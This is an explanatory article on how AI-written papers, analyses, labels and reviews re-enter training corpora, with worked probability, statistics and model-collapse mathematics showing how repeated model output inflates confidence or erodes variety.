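# AI-written science as training data for later scientific models

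## How a model's own output can return as training data

Researchers use AI models to write papers, run analyses, label data and summarise the literature, and developers train later models on what those researchers publish. Part of what a new model learns about science therefore comes from older models. The worry is that a later model can be trained on an earlier model's guess as if it were an independent finding.

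Suppose a researcher asks a language model what might contribute to a certain disease, and the model names a gene based on patterns in older papers. The researcher finds the suggestion plausible and includes it in a review article. Two other groups then cite the review for the claim that the gene affects the disease. A year later, a developer trains a new model on a collection of scientific papers that includes all three, so the training data contains three published sources for a claim that nobody has tested.

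This is re-entry: the return of a model's output, directly or through other people's publications, into the training corpus of a later model.

### What training does with a document

A training corpus is the fixed collection of text and data on which a developer trains one model. Scientific papers can make up a good part of it. For example, Dolma, an open corpus used to train the language model OLMo, contains tens of millions of scholarly papers, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records.

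A language model learns by predicting the text in its corpus. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. The program then slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the one that came next would have received a higher probability. It repeats this across the corpus. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true or where its author got it. Three documents that link the gene to the disease make the model more likely to link them too.

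Developers train a world model, by contrast, to represent how the world works and to give probabilities for statements about it. If asked whether the gene affects the disease, it should return a probability, such as 10%.

Philosophers call such a number a degree of belief, or credence: in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident in a possibility has a credence of 0.8 in it. The prior is the probability of a statement before some piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. One rule connects them. After learning the evidence E, the new probability of a statement S should equal the old probability of S given E:

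P_new(S) = P_old(S | E) = P_old(S and E) / P_old(E)

Suppose the prior for the gene claim is 10%, and a laboratory gets a result that would occur 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The probability of getting the result is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 with the claim true, plus 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 with the claim false. The posterior is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule requires E to state all the new evidence. For the three documents about the gene, that evidence includes how the claim got into them. A model that gave each document the weight of a separate experiment would be updating on experiments that never took place.

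The best-known plan for a world model that answers with probabilities is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the research organisation LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that generates theories to explain its data and averages over all the plausible ones when it answers. In the current version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), most text enters the training data only as a record that somebody made a claim. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many people asserting that the Earth is flat need not raise the probability the model assigns to that claim, because a shared false belief explains their statements better. A review article and two papers that repeat a model's guess are a harder case, because they look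 like ordinary science.

### The routes of re-entry

Model output probably returns as training data most often through article text. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimate in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that 89% of the open-access biomedical papers they studied from December 2025 showed signs of being written or edited with a large language model (LLM).

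AI-run analyses enter the training data by the same route, but they add numerical results. A model writes the code, chooses the statistical test and reports an estimate, which then appears in the results section like any other. Handing this kind of work to a model does not always go well. Wang and colleagues report a randomised study in which 103 teams assessed whether published research could be reproduced. Teams without AI scored 94%, teams with AI assistance 91%, and teams in which the AI led about 37%.

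Model output can return as datasets and annotations, without any accompanying prose. A model labels cell images, or extracts pairs of genes and diseases from abstracts, and somebody publishes the labels as a table. A later model trains on the table, and unless a column records how each label was produced, nothing marks the labels as machine-made. A single item can have wide effects through such data. In one experiment that the survey describes, one malicious abstract substantially changed how drugs ranked as treatments for diseases when researchers computed the rankings from a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of linked statements. Because the attack was deliberate, the result is evidence of how much damage one document can do, but not of how often accidental errors do the same.

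Summaries and review articles, the route in the gene example, restate claims apart from the data behind them, and later authors often cite the summary or review instead of the original work. Reference lists are another route, because language models sometimes invent references. Once an index or a later paper repeats an invented reference, it appears to have a citation history.

Unlike all of these, peer reviews carry judgments about science. Some conferences publish their reviews, and developers train AI reviewers on them. The survey's examples include SPARK, a system whose developers trained an evaluator on public conference reviews and used it to filter newly generated research ideas. If a model wrote some of those reviews, its preferences can affect which ideas survive before anyone writes a paper about them.

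Researchers have separately documented that AI-assisted material enters the scientific record and that developers reuse that record. Wang and colleagues found no case in which someone had traced the complete loop by following a particular AI-made paper or review into a known corpus, showing that it materially changed a named later model, and then showing that this model altered a later publication or decision. They attribute this to missing provenance, the record of who or what produced a document, when, and from what. The lack of a complete trace is only weak evidence that the loop is harmless, because a complete loop would be very hard to see without provenance.

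### Retrieval is a different mechanism

A deployed system can also pick up AI-written text without training. Many assistants run a search while answering, copy the pages they find into the model's context window (the text available to the model for that one answer) and generate the answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a page disappears from the web, the next search no longer finds it, but a claim that has influenced the weights stays until the developer retrains or otherwise alters the model. Retrieval also lets users check the source, because the system can cite the page it used. A model that answers from its weights alone cannot attribute the answer to any particular document.

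Retrieval also has feedback problems. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a process in which AI-made pages first crowd out other sources in search results, and low-quality or hostile pages then get into the evidence for answers. Druck and Smith (2026), of the company Graphite Growth, simulated a narrower version in *RAG Collapse*. They had a model answer a question from web references, expanded an answer into an online article, added the article to the references and asked again. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time, and a single self-written reference was sometimes enough to start the narrowing. Control runs without self-written references did not collapse.

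That figure should not be applied to scientific search, because the test used questions such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?" and two of the three set-ups assumed that the search engine would return the model's own articles. Retrieved AI text can still reach training data. If a system uses it to write an answer and a researcher publishes that answer, the answer becomes available for the next training corpus.

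### Three harms that people confuse

People who discuss the return of model output as training data often use the term "model collapse", which means a loss of accuracy or variety in models trained over successive generations on model-generated data. The term covers two separate harms but leaves out a third.

When a model learns from a finite sample of another model's output, it can lose rare findings and variety, even if no false statement enters the corpus. Druck and Smith explain this with a die. A fair die rolled ten times has roughly a one-in-six chance of never showing a 2. If that happens and the die is reweighted to match those ten rolls, it will never show a 2 again.

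Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured something like this in peer review in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*. They trained a reviewer model on official reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and had it review the 2024 papers. They then trained successors on different mixtures of official and generated reviews. The successor trained only on generated reviews gave the low rating of 3 less often than the one trained only on official reviews (11.2% of the time against 20.1%), and its reviews of the same paper were about 11% more alike. Its recommendations matched the official ones almost as often (72.5% against 74.6%), so someone who checked only agreement with the official reviews would have noticed little difference.

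Errors can build up when models train on the output of earlier models. If a model confuses two genes with similar names, its successor learns the mistake and adds some of its own. This can happen without any loss of variety, and the mistake may be in the most common statement in the corpus, whereas sampling tends to lose rare cases.

The harm in the gene example is that the world model's confidence rises without new evidence. One review and two citations do not justify raising its probability from 10% to 60%, even if the gene does turn out to affect the disease. Bengio and colleagues treat overconfidence as a safety hazard because a system may settle on one explanation when another fits the data equally well. If only the other explanation implies that an action is dangerous, the system will miss the danger.

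A remedy for one harm can leave another in place. Ho and colleagues cite work in which keeping real data alongside generated data reduced or prevented degradation in certain settings. But keeping every human-written paper in the corpus doesn't remove the three documents about the gene, which would still appear to be three sources for one guess.

### Polished prose and originated claims

A paper can contain a lot of AI-written wording without making any claim that originated with a model. The machine-learning paper *Closing the Loop* (2026) states that its authors used generative AI to improve wording, find related work and restructure code they had written, but not to form hypotheses, derive proofs, analyse data or interpret results. If this is accurate (readers have only the authors' word for it), a later model that trains on the paper gets the results of experiments that people designed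 and interpreted, in English that a model edited. The literature search is less clear-cut, because the authors checked every reference against its source but a model still had some influence on which earlier work they found.

The 89% estimate measures wording. Holzwarth and colleagues compare how often papers use certain marker words, such as "delves", with how often they would have used them had the trend before ChatGPT continued. In text samples of equal length, they find signs of LLM use in 68% of Discussion passages and 32% of Methods passages. Authors interpret their results and speculate in the Discussion, so a model's suggestion could most easily enter there. But authors who wanted help only with their prose might well produce the same pattern, since a Discussion takes more writing than a list of reagents, and word counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

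A claim that originates with a model is not always a problem. If a model proposes a gene and a laboratory then tests it, the result is new evidence, and the probability that the claim is true given that evidence does not depend on who had the idea. It does matter whether a verifier has checked the claim. A verifier is a check that can reject generated data, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a human expert. But a sentence in a review article may read the same whether or not the claim was checked.

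No single kind of evidence covers the whole loop. Probability theory shows how to weigh sources that depend on one another, but not how many do. The mathematics of repeated training identifies conditions under which generated data degrades a model, and experiments show whether real networks behave that way, with and without a verifier. Measurements of the literature help estimate how much AI-written text is available for training, and the documentation of scientific corpora helps show how much of it is included and whether its provenance is preserved. Detector tests help show whether a developer could separate it out afterwards. Case reports can establish that invented claims have been cited, but they are a poor guide to how common this is. Scientific databases stored machine-made predictions long before chatbots existed, so they provide a longer record of what happens to such entries once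 other people rely on them. The Scientist AI papers raise the design question of whether a model that receives statements only as claims, not as established facts, can identify which of them share a source.

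## Probability theory: when a model counts its own output as evidence

A model provably gains no new information about the world from an output it computed from data it already has.

Let H be a hypothesis, such as the claim that the gene affects the disease, and let D be everything in the training corpus that bears on it. The model produces an output R, such as a sentence for the review article. Suppose the prompt contains no information about the gene. Then R depends only on D and the random numbers the program uses to choose between possible words. Those numbers come from a generator that has no connection with genes or diseases, so they are independent of H and D.

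Once D is known, only the random numbers can change R, and their distribution is the same whether H is true or false. So R is equally probable either way:

P(R | D, H) = P(R | D, not H) = P(R | D)

Bayes' rule, with D already taken into account, then gives

P(H | D, R) = P(H | D) × P(R | D, H) / P(R | D) = P(H | D)

The fraction is 1, so the posterior does not change. Every step still holds if R is a batch of a thousand outputs instead of one sentence.

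The proof requires that the model has D and computes P(H | D) correctly. If either condition fails, an output can be informative. The proof holds whether or not R is true, and no matter who publishes it.

### Three restatements of one result

Bayes' rule is easier to follow in odds. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For the laboratory result in the gene example, the ratio is 60% / 20% = 3. If we start from even odds instead of the 10% prior used earlier, to keep the arithmetic simple, the result raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

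Now a model that holds this result writes that the gene affects the disease, and a review and two later papers repeat the sentence. A successor trains on the laboratory result and on all three documents. By the proof above, each document has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds should stay at 3 to 1. If the successor gives each one the weight of a fresh experiment, it gets

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

or odds of 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988.

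One in four claims with exactly this much real support is false. If a model assigns each of them a 0.988 probability of being true, its implied error rate is about one in 82, and its actual error rate is about twenty times as high.

The inflated odds also make the mistake harder to correct. Suppose a larger experiment produces a result that is nine times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. The correct odds fall from 3:1 to 1:3, and the probability drops to 25%. The odds of the model that double-counted fall from 81:1 to 9:1, so it still assigns the claim a 90% probability.

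If four laboratories had each run their own experiment and got the same result, odds of 81 to 1 would have been correct. The sentences in the corpus could be identical in both cases, so whether the justified probability is 0.988 or 0.75 depends only on where they came from.

### Learning a rate from one's own predictions

Many scientific questions concern a rate. Suppose a drug has had one trial with two patients, both of whom responded, and that every response rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible beforehand. Statisticians describe the uncertainty about the rate with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters both start at 1 in this case. Each patient who responds adds 1 to the first parameter, and each who does not adds 1 to the second, so two responses give Beta(3,1).

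The mean of a Beta(a,b) distribution is a/(a + b), here 0.75. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)), here 0.19. The central 95% of the distribution runs from about 0.29 to 0.99, a wide range, as expected after two patients.

Suppose a model with this distribution generates 96 predictions about further patients and is then updated on them as if they were patient records. Each prediction is a "response" with probability 0.75, so on average 72 are responses and 24 are not. The typical result of the update is therefore Beta(75,25). The mean is still 0.75, but the standard deviation has shrunk to about 0.04, and the 95% range is roughly 0.66 to 0.83. Nobody has treated a third patient, so the standard deviation should still be 0.19.

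*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* states that a rational agent cannot expect new information to shift its beliefs in any particular direction. Predictions sampled from the model's own probabilities have the same distribution that the model predicts for real data, so updating on them narrows the spread without shifting its average estimate. Checking only whether the average had drifted would therefore not reveal the problem.

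The average does change if the model outputs only its most likely answer. A response is more likely than not, so the model predicts a response all 96 times. The distribution becomes Beta(99,1), with a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.01. This is probably closer to practice, since a researcher who asks a model about a gene usually wants its best answer rather than a random draw.

The timing of the model's updates also matters. If it makes all 96 predictions before retraining, its new mean will usually lie within a few hundredths of 0.75. The model then assigns far too much certainty to that value, though the data from the two patients did at least suggest it. If it updates after every prediction, chance results in early predictions affect later ones, and the process is a Pólya urn. The urn starts with three red balls and one blue ball. Each draw takes out a ball at random and returns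 it with another of the same colour, so after 96 draws the urn holds 100 balls.

The share of red balls represents the model's estimate. It starts at 0.75, rises to 0.8 if the first draw is red and falls to 0.6 if it is blue. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. A sequence like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is a martingale. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the share less, so the share settles down. But one urn may settle near 0.5 and another near 0.95, depending mostly on the first few draws. Across many urns, the final shares have a standard deviation of about 0.19, which matches the uncertainty that remained after the two patients. A model using only the data from its own urn would calculate a standard deviation of about 0.04.

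The match with 0.19 follows from a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Under mild conditions, a Bayesian model that repeatedly predicts the next observation, adds the prediction to its data and updates will settle on some value. If one repeats this process many times from the same real data, the values it settles on are distributed exactly as the original posterior. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) builds a method of statistical inference on this theorem.

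Their worked example has ten real observations from a bell curve with a true mean of 2. The posterior for the mean centres on 1.84, with a standard deviation of 0.30 by their formula. They then let the model generate 1,000 further observations from its own predictions, in many separate runs. The estimated mean levelled off at a different number in each run, and the distribution of these end points closely matched the posterior. Someone who mistook a single run for real data would get a posterior standard deviation of 0.03 by the same formula, centred on a number that typically lies about 0.3 away from 1.84.

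A statistician can generate data from a model to see how much uncertainty remains given the real data. This works because the statistician knows the data are simulated and compares many runs. When a model's output re-enters the training data, the later model gets a single run, unlabeled and mixed with real observations.

*Context Collapse* (2026) proves a related result for linear regression fitted repeatedly to its own generated responses. If every round keeps all the earlier synthetic data, the sequence of models converges and its error stays bounded, whereas a model refitted each time to fresh synthetic data alone diverges. But a process can converge to a value determined by chance, as the share of red balls in the urn does.

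### Self-delusion in sequence models

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) traced the same error, which they call self-delusion, in sequence models. These models, which include language models, predict the next item in a series. The paper's smallest example has two boxes.

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model trains on recordings of the expert. When the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly infer that the prize is there.

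Now suppose the model takes the expert's place without being told where the prize is. Its training gives each box a probability of one half, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it infers that the prize must be in box 1 and predicts success with certainty. If it had picked box 2, it would have inferred with equal certainty that the prize was there.

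The remedy of Ortega and colleagues comes from the mathematics of causation, which distinguishes observing an event from bringing it about. An event that somebody brings about from outside is an intervention, written do(a) for an action a. The location of the prize caused the expert's choice, so the choice is evidence about the location. It had no influence on the model's random pick. With θ for the location,

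P(θ | a) = 1 if θ = a, when the expert chose

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2, when the model chose

The no-new-evidence result can also be written as a likelihood ratio. The model's pick is equally probable under both arrangements, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The delusion comes from treating the model's pick as if it had the likelihood ratio of the expert's pick.

In a second example, a slot machine has one arm that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. An expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model imitated this expert for twenty rounds without being told which arm was best. When it treated its own past pulls as observations, it settled mainly on a wrong arm in two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues print. In one of those two, it pulled arm 3 almost every time, although only five of the twenty pulls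 paid out. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it moved towards the best arm in all three runs.

Losing did not help because of the probabilities in their set-up. The expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best arm as if any other given arm were best (0.6 against 0.1). A loss on arm 3 is only a third as likely if arm 3 is best (0.25 against 0.75). When the model treats its own pull of arm 3 as the expert's and then loses, the two ratios multiply to double the odds that arm 3 is best. Three runs of each kind are more an illustration than a test, but the doubling follows from the set-up.

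Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to training data. They write that if a language model generates a lot of text and this text joins the web corpus it is retrained on, relearning "will only confirm the model's biases". But they add that the difference between observing and intervening is small when other evidence already determines the answer. A claim supported by a hundred real experiments gains little when a model repeats it, so the danger is mostly with claims that have little evidence.

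Their remedy is hard to apply to a corpus. It treats a word the model produced and the same word from someone else as two different symbols, so somebody must record the source of each word. A history of three yes-or-no items then has 64 possible forms instead of 8. The training method they propose also needs an expert to show what the right action would have been. When they wrote, how to train a model from recordings alone was an open problem.

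### Sensor networks and data incest

Engineers who combine readings from several sensors know double-counting well, and some call it data incest. Suppose vehicle A measures the position of a van and sends its estimate to vehicle B, which merges that estimate with its own and sends the result back. If A treats the result as independent of its own estimate, it counts its own measurement twice.

Precision is 1 divided by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. When independent estimates are combined, their precisions add. Two independent estimates with variance 1 each combine into one with precision 2 and variance 0.5. If the second is a copy of the first, the combined estimate still has variance 1.

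Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, split each of two estimates into a private part and a shared part. If each private part has precision 1 and the shared part has precision 2, the correct total precision is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Treating the estimates as independent gives 3 + 3 = 6, because it counts the shared part twice.

In most networks nobody can track which information came from where. Covariance intersection, which Noack, Sijs and colleagues credit to Julier and Uhlmann (1997), does not need to know this. It multiplies one estimate's precision by a weight ω between 0 and 1 and the other's by 1 − ω, then adds the results. With equal weights, the example gives 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, which counts the shared information once in full and each estimate's private information at half. If neither original estimate overstates its precision, the combined estimate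 doesn't either, whatever the correlation between the originals.

The drawback is that the method loses information, in this case giving a precision of 3 where 4 was available. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) points out that when two single numbers have equal variance, adding the second does not increase the method's stated precision. With variances of 1 and 4, the method keeps the estimate with variance 1 and drops the other.

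For the gene, the same caution would mean averaging the logarithms of the four likelihood ratios, whereas the careless successor adds them. The combined ratio would then be 3, which is correct for one experiment and three restatements but too low for four real experiments, where it should be 81. A world model that applied this rule to the whole literature would never become overconfident through repetition, but it also could not learn from replication.

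Forsling and colleagues simulated a network that does not correct for double-counting. A car and a truck track a van approaching a junction, and they exchange and merge their estimates as if these were independent. The merged estimate was fairly good at first. As the double-counting built up, its calculated uncertainty became so small that new measurements hardly changed it, and when the van turned, the estimate continued straight. This is the same resistance to correction as in the 81-to-1 example. Estimates merged with covariance intersection followed the van. These results come from one simulated scenario, though Forsling and colleagues call the failure typical.

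Two trackers can make correlated errors even if they never communicate. If a van they are both following swerves unpredictably, both will miss the swerve in the same direction. Similarly, two research groups that never read each other's work but ask the same language model for help may make correlated errors, even though a citation graph would show the groups as independent.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, lists some responses besides covariance intersection. Where possible, a sensor should transmit only what its latest measurement adds, not its whole updated estimate. Operators should also compare actual errors with the errors the system predicts, and treat a lasting mismatch as a sign of an overlooked correlation. Scientists can do something like the first by publishing their data separately from their conclusions. Comparing errors requires cases where the truth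 eventually becomes known, which takes years for many scientific claims.

### Repetition among people

Economists have studied the same mistake in people. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) model a group whose members talk to one another repeatedly and fail to allow for repetition in what they hear, which they call persuasion bias. In their model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected that person is as well as how accurate. However, in an experiment reported in *Influential listeners* by Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), influence also depended on listening to many others. Both findings suggest that a much-cited review could shape a literature out of proportion to its evidence, although neither study looked at scientists.

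Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people can correct for repetition when they know exactly how it arises. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for better estimates. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable signal. One group saw all four signals. The other saw A's signal and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. The second group could work out the other three signals from these, so both groups had the same information.

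In one task, the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate was their mean, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who just averages these gets 9.88, because A's signal then has a weight of 62.5% where it should have 25%. (The true number was 10, so in this task the faulty method happened to come closer. Over the whole experiment it cost people money.)

Many participants averaged the messages even though they had read detailed instructions and passed a quiz on how the messages arose. Enke and Zimmermann scored neglect on a scale from 0, for the rational estimate, to 1, for plain averaging. According to their appendix, the median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the averages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the raw signals. Most people either corrected fully or hardly at all, a split that the median doesn't show.

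Most participants could do the arithmetic once they noticed that it was needed. In a version with only two messages, the median score fell to 0, and when participants saw both kinds of information side by side, the vast majority gave rational answers. Readers of scientific papers have a harder task, because they have no diagram showing which paper drew on which.

### How many sources ten reports are worth

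When reports overlap only partly, a standard formula gives a rough idea of how much they are worth together. Suppose k reports each estimate the same quantity with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average of n independent reports has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of sources:

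n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation r between reports is 0, ten reports count as ten independent ones. If r is 1, they count as one, and if r is 0.5, they count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more reports at a correlation of 0.5 hardly helps, because the effective number of reports, n, can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case. A hundred such reports count as 1.98.

Correlated errors greatly reduce how much agreement between reports should raise a probability. If the errors follow a bell curve and each report alone has a likelihood ratio of 3, ten independent reports that agree multiply the odds by 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000. If the errors are correlated at 0.5, ten agreeing reports multiply the odds by 3 to the power of 1.8, or about 7.4. Starting from even odds, this raises the probability to 0.88 instead of near-certainty.

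Applying the formula to a literature is difficult because papers do not include r. The formula also assumes that every pair of reports is equally correlated and that the reader can do no better than average them. In the experiment by Enke and Zimmermann, the plain average of the four overlapping messages is as precise as the average of about 2.3 independent signals, but a participant who used the known structure could recover all four signals. A record of who drew on whom can therefore let the reader recover evidence that a blanket discount would throw away. Without that record, the reader has to weigh several possible histories, and the Scientist AI design leaves this inference to the model.

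### When a model's output does carry information

A model's output adds no new evidence for a reader who already has the data behind it, but readers often do not have that data. If a company trains a model on unpublished trial results for a drug, the model's output about the drug can inform anyone who has not seen those results, just as the expert's choice of box informs an onlooker.

A model's repeated outputs can tell a reader no more than the private data behind them. Suppose those data consist of one test, which is positive 60% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. The model reports the outcome correctly 80% of the time and reverses it otherwise. It says "yes" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 if the hypothesis is true, and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if it is false. One "yes" therefore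 has a likelihood ratio of 1.75. If the reporting errors are independent, two have a joint ratio of 2.5 and three a ratio of 2.85. Further repeats approach 3 but never pass it, because they only clarify what the one test showed. A reader who multiplied three ratios of 1.75, as if each "yes" came from a separate test, would get 5.4.

Two large models usually share much of their training data, so only the part of D that one has and the other lacks can make their agreement informative. New data can also come from the prompt, if a researcher pastes in fresh measurements, or from the researcher's judgement. The researcher who found the gene suggestion plausible may have had unpublished observations in mind, in which case her decision to print it is evidence. If she relied on the same old papers as the model, her decision adds nothing for a reader who has those papers, but her review would probably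 read the same in both cases.

The result also assumes a reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion from its data, which no real system has done. For example, the rules of arithmetic determine whether 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is prime, so an ideal reasoner who knows the rules knows the answer. A real reader may be unsure until shown that the number equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. These factors contain no new data about the world, but the reader can multiply them and become certain that the number is not prime.

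The Scientist AI design by Bengio and colleagues allows generated statements to improve a model's estimates. The network is trained to approximate the exact posterior given a fixed dataset, and how well it does so depends on the available computing power. A second component can therefore propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, for the network to evaluate. A good sketch may justify more confidence in a conjecture than the network's direct guess. The sketch supplies computation, which can at best bring the estimate to the posterior that the data already warranted. Reading the same sketch in three papers adds nothing beyond reading it once. A bare assertion that the conjecture is true supplies much less, since a later model cannot check the steps, which is why proof checkers matter so much for generated mathematics.

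In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a reasoning model trained on its own answers as if they were correct. Its performance improved significantly, then collapsed. The early gain is consistent with the idea that extra computation helped the model use information it already had, but the result does not prove this. Stopping training at the right time preserved most of the gain. The researchers chose when to stop by using a small set of problems with known answers that the model had not supplied.

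## Mathematics of repeated training on generated data

Theorists who study repeated training usually replace the language model with something simpler, such as a bell curve or a straight line, so that they can calculate what happens in each round, or generation. They fit a first model to real data, sample synthetic data from it, fit a second model to that sample, and so on. Each model is the best fit to the data it receives, which is closer to how developers train language models than updating a posterior would be.

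### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues first formalised model collapse and attributed it to three kinds of error. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists these as statistical approximation error, functional expressivity error and functional approximation error.

Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples. Suppose one document in a corpus of a million reports a rare side effect of a drug. If a model learns the corpus's frequencies perfectly and samples a million new documents from them, the probability that none mentions the side effect is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If three documents in the original corpus report it, the probability is about 5%.

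Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the true distribution, however much data it gets. For example, patients may fall into two groups, one with high values on a test and one with low values. A single bell curve fitted to all of them predicts the most patients between the groups, where there may be none. The next generation of the model then trains on data that includes these nonexistent patients.

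Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may stop too early or favour some solutions over others, even if the model could represent the true distribution and the data are plentiful.

Sampling is the easiest of these to analyse, but a model can drift without it. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate data by gradually removing noise, when each round of training includes a fixed share of fresh real data. It finds that the error from stopping the noise removal early can alone move the model progressively away from the real distribution.

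### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Take measurements that follow a bell curve with variance σ². The maximum-likelihood fit, the curve under which the sample is most probable, uses the sample's own mean and the average squared distance from it. Because the sample mean lies in the middle of the sample, these distances come out slightly too small. With n measurements, the fitted variance is on average

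σ² × (n − 1)/n

When a Gaussian is fitted by maximum likelihood to n = 100 samples, its expected variance is 99% of the true variance σ². If each generation trains only on 100 samples from the previous one, the expected variance after t generations is σ² × 0.99^t, which halves about every 69 generations (ln 2 / −ln 0.99).

In most runs, the variance shrinks faster than the average across runs does. It changes by a random factor each generation, and a few runs in which it grows raise the average. In the median run, the variance halves in about 34 generations.

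The fitted mean also moves by a random step in each generation. The steps get smaller as the variance shrinks, and the expected squared distance between the fitted mean and the true mean never exceeds σ².

Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which removes the average shrinkage and keeps the expected variance at σ². The expected squared distance of the mean from the true mean then grows by σ²/100 every generation, and Shumailov and colleagues proved that the error diverges in this version. As Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, the drift of the mean causes the divergence, whereas the loss of rare cases can add only a bounded amount of error.

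That divergence occurs in the average over many runs, which grows without limit because the variance becomes very large in rare runs. In a single run, the variance still shrinks towards zero with probability one, so the mean eventually stops moving, usually within two of the original standard deviations from the true value. Whether the expected error diverges depends on whether the variance estimate divides by 99 or by 100, but variety is lost in both cases.

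### Replacement against accumulation

The bell-curve example assumes replacement, in which each generation's data takes the place of all earlier data. Under accumulation, developers add each new batch to the real data and all earlier synthetic data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two regimes for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, extending an earlier calculation for replacement by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe. An outcome is a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from n real examples. It then generates new outcomes for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model estimates the weights again. The error is the expected squared gap between a model's predictions and the true outcome without noise. After t generations, it is

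σ²d/(n − d − 1) × t under replacement

σ²d/(n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/t²) under accumulation

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645, so the error under accumulation stays below twice the first model's error, whereas under replacement it grows steadily.

When each generation's data is added to the earlier data, the new batch in generation i makes up 1/i of the total. Its noise therefore shifts the estimated weights by 1/i of what it would if the model were trained on that batch alone, and its contribution to the squared error is scaled by 1/i². When new data replaces the earlier data, the model trains only on the newest batch, so every generation adds its noise in full.

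Gerstgrasser and colleagues also describe a halfway case, which Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe pointed out to them. The developer throws away old data but generates a larger synthetic batch each time, as large as the accumulated dataset would have been. The terms then fall as 1/i, and the error grows without limit, but only as fast as a logarithm. With 10 inputs and 111 examples per batch, the formulas give these errors, in units of σ²:

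| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing batches | Accumulation | The same amount of real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 | 0.001 |

The last column assumes that someone measures new real outcomes for the same inputs in every round. Accumulating synthetic data keeps the error bounded, but by generation 100 the error is 163 times as large as it would have been with real data. After ninety-nine synthetic batches, the model is slightly worse than the first one.

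The theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear, that there are at least two more examples than input variables, and that every batch is the same size. It also assumes that no new real data ever arrives, which makes it pessimistic in that respect.

By the same arithmetic, replacement also keeps the error within the same limit as accumulation if the synthetic batch grows with the square of the generation number. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) derives a similar bound for accumulation in another statistical setting, and finds that accumulation has no extra benefit when sample sizes grow at every step.

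Accumulation does not always prevent collapse, either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) analyses maximum-likelihood fitting in general and shows that, under standard assumptions, accumulation avoids collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided that sample sizes grow with a power of the logarithm of the number of generations. But the paper also constructs artificial cases in which maximum likelihood would recover the true distribution from enough real data, yet collapses arbitrarily fast once synthetic data accumulates. The paper suggests that the main difference is smoothness, roughly the condition that the likelihood changes gradually as the model's parameters change.

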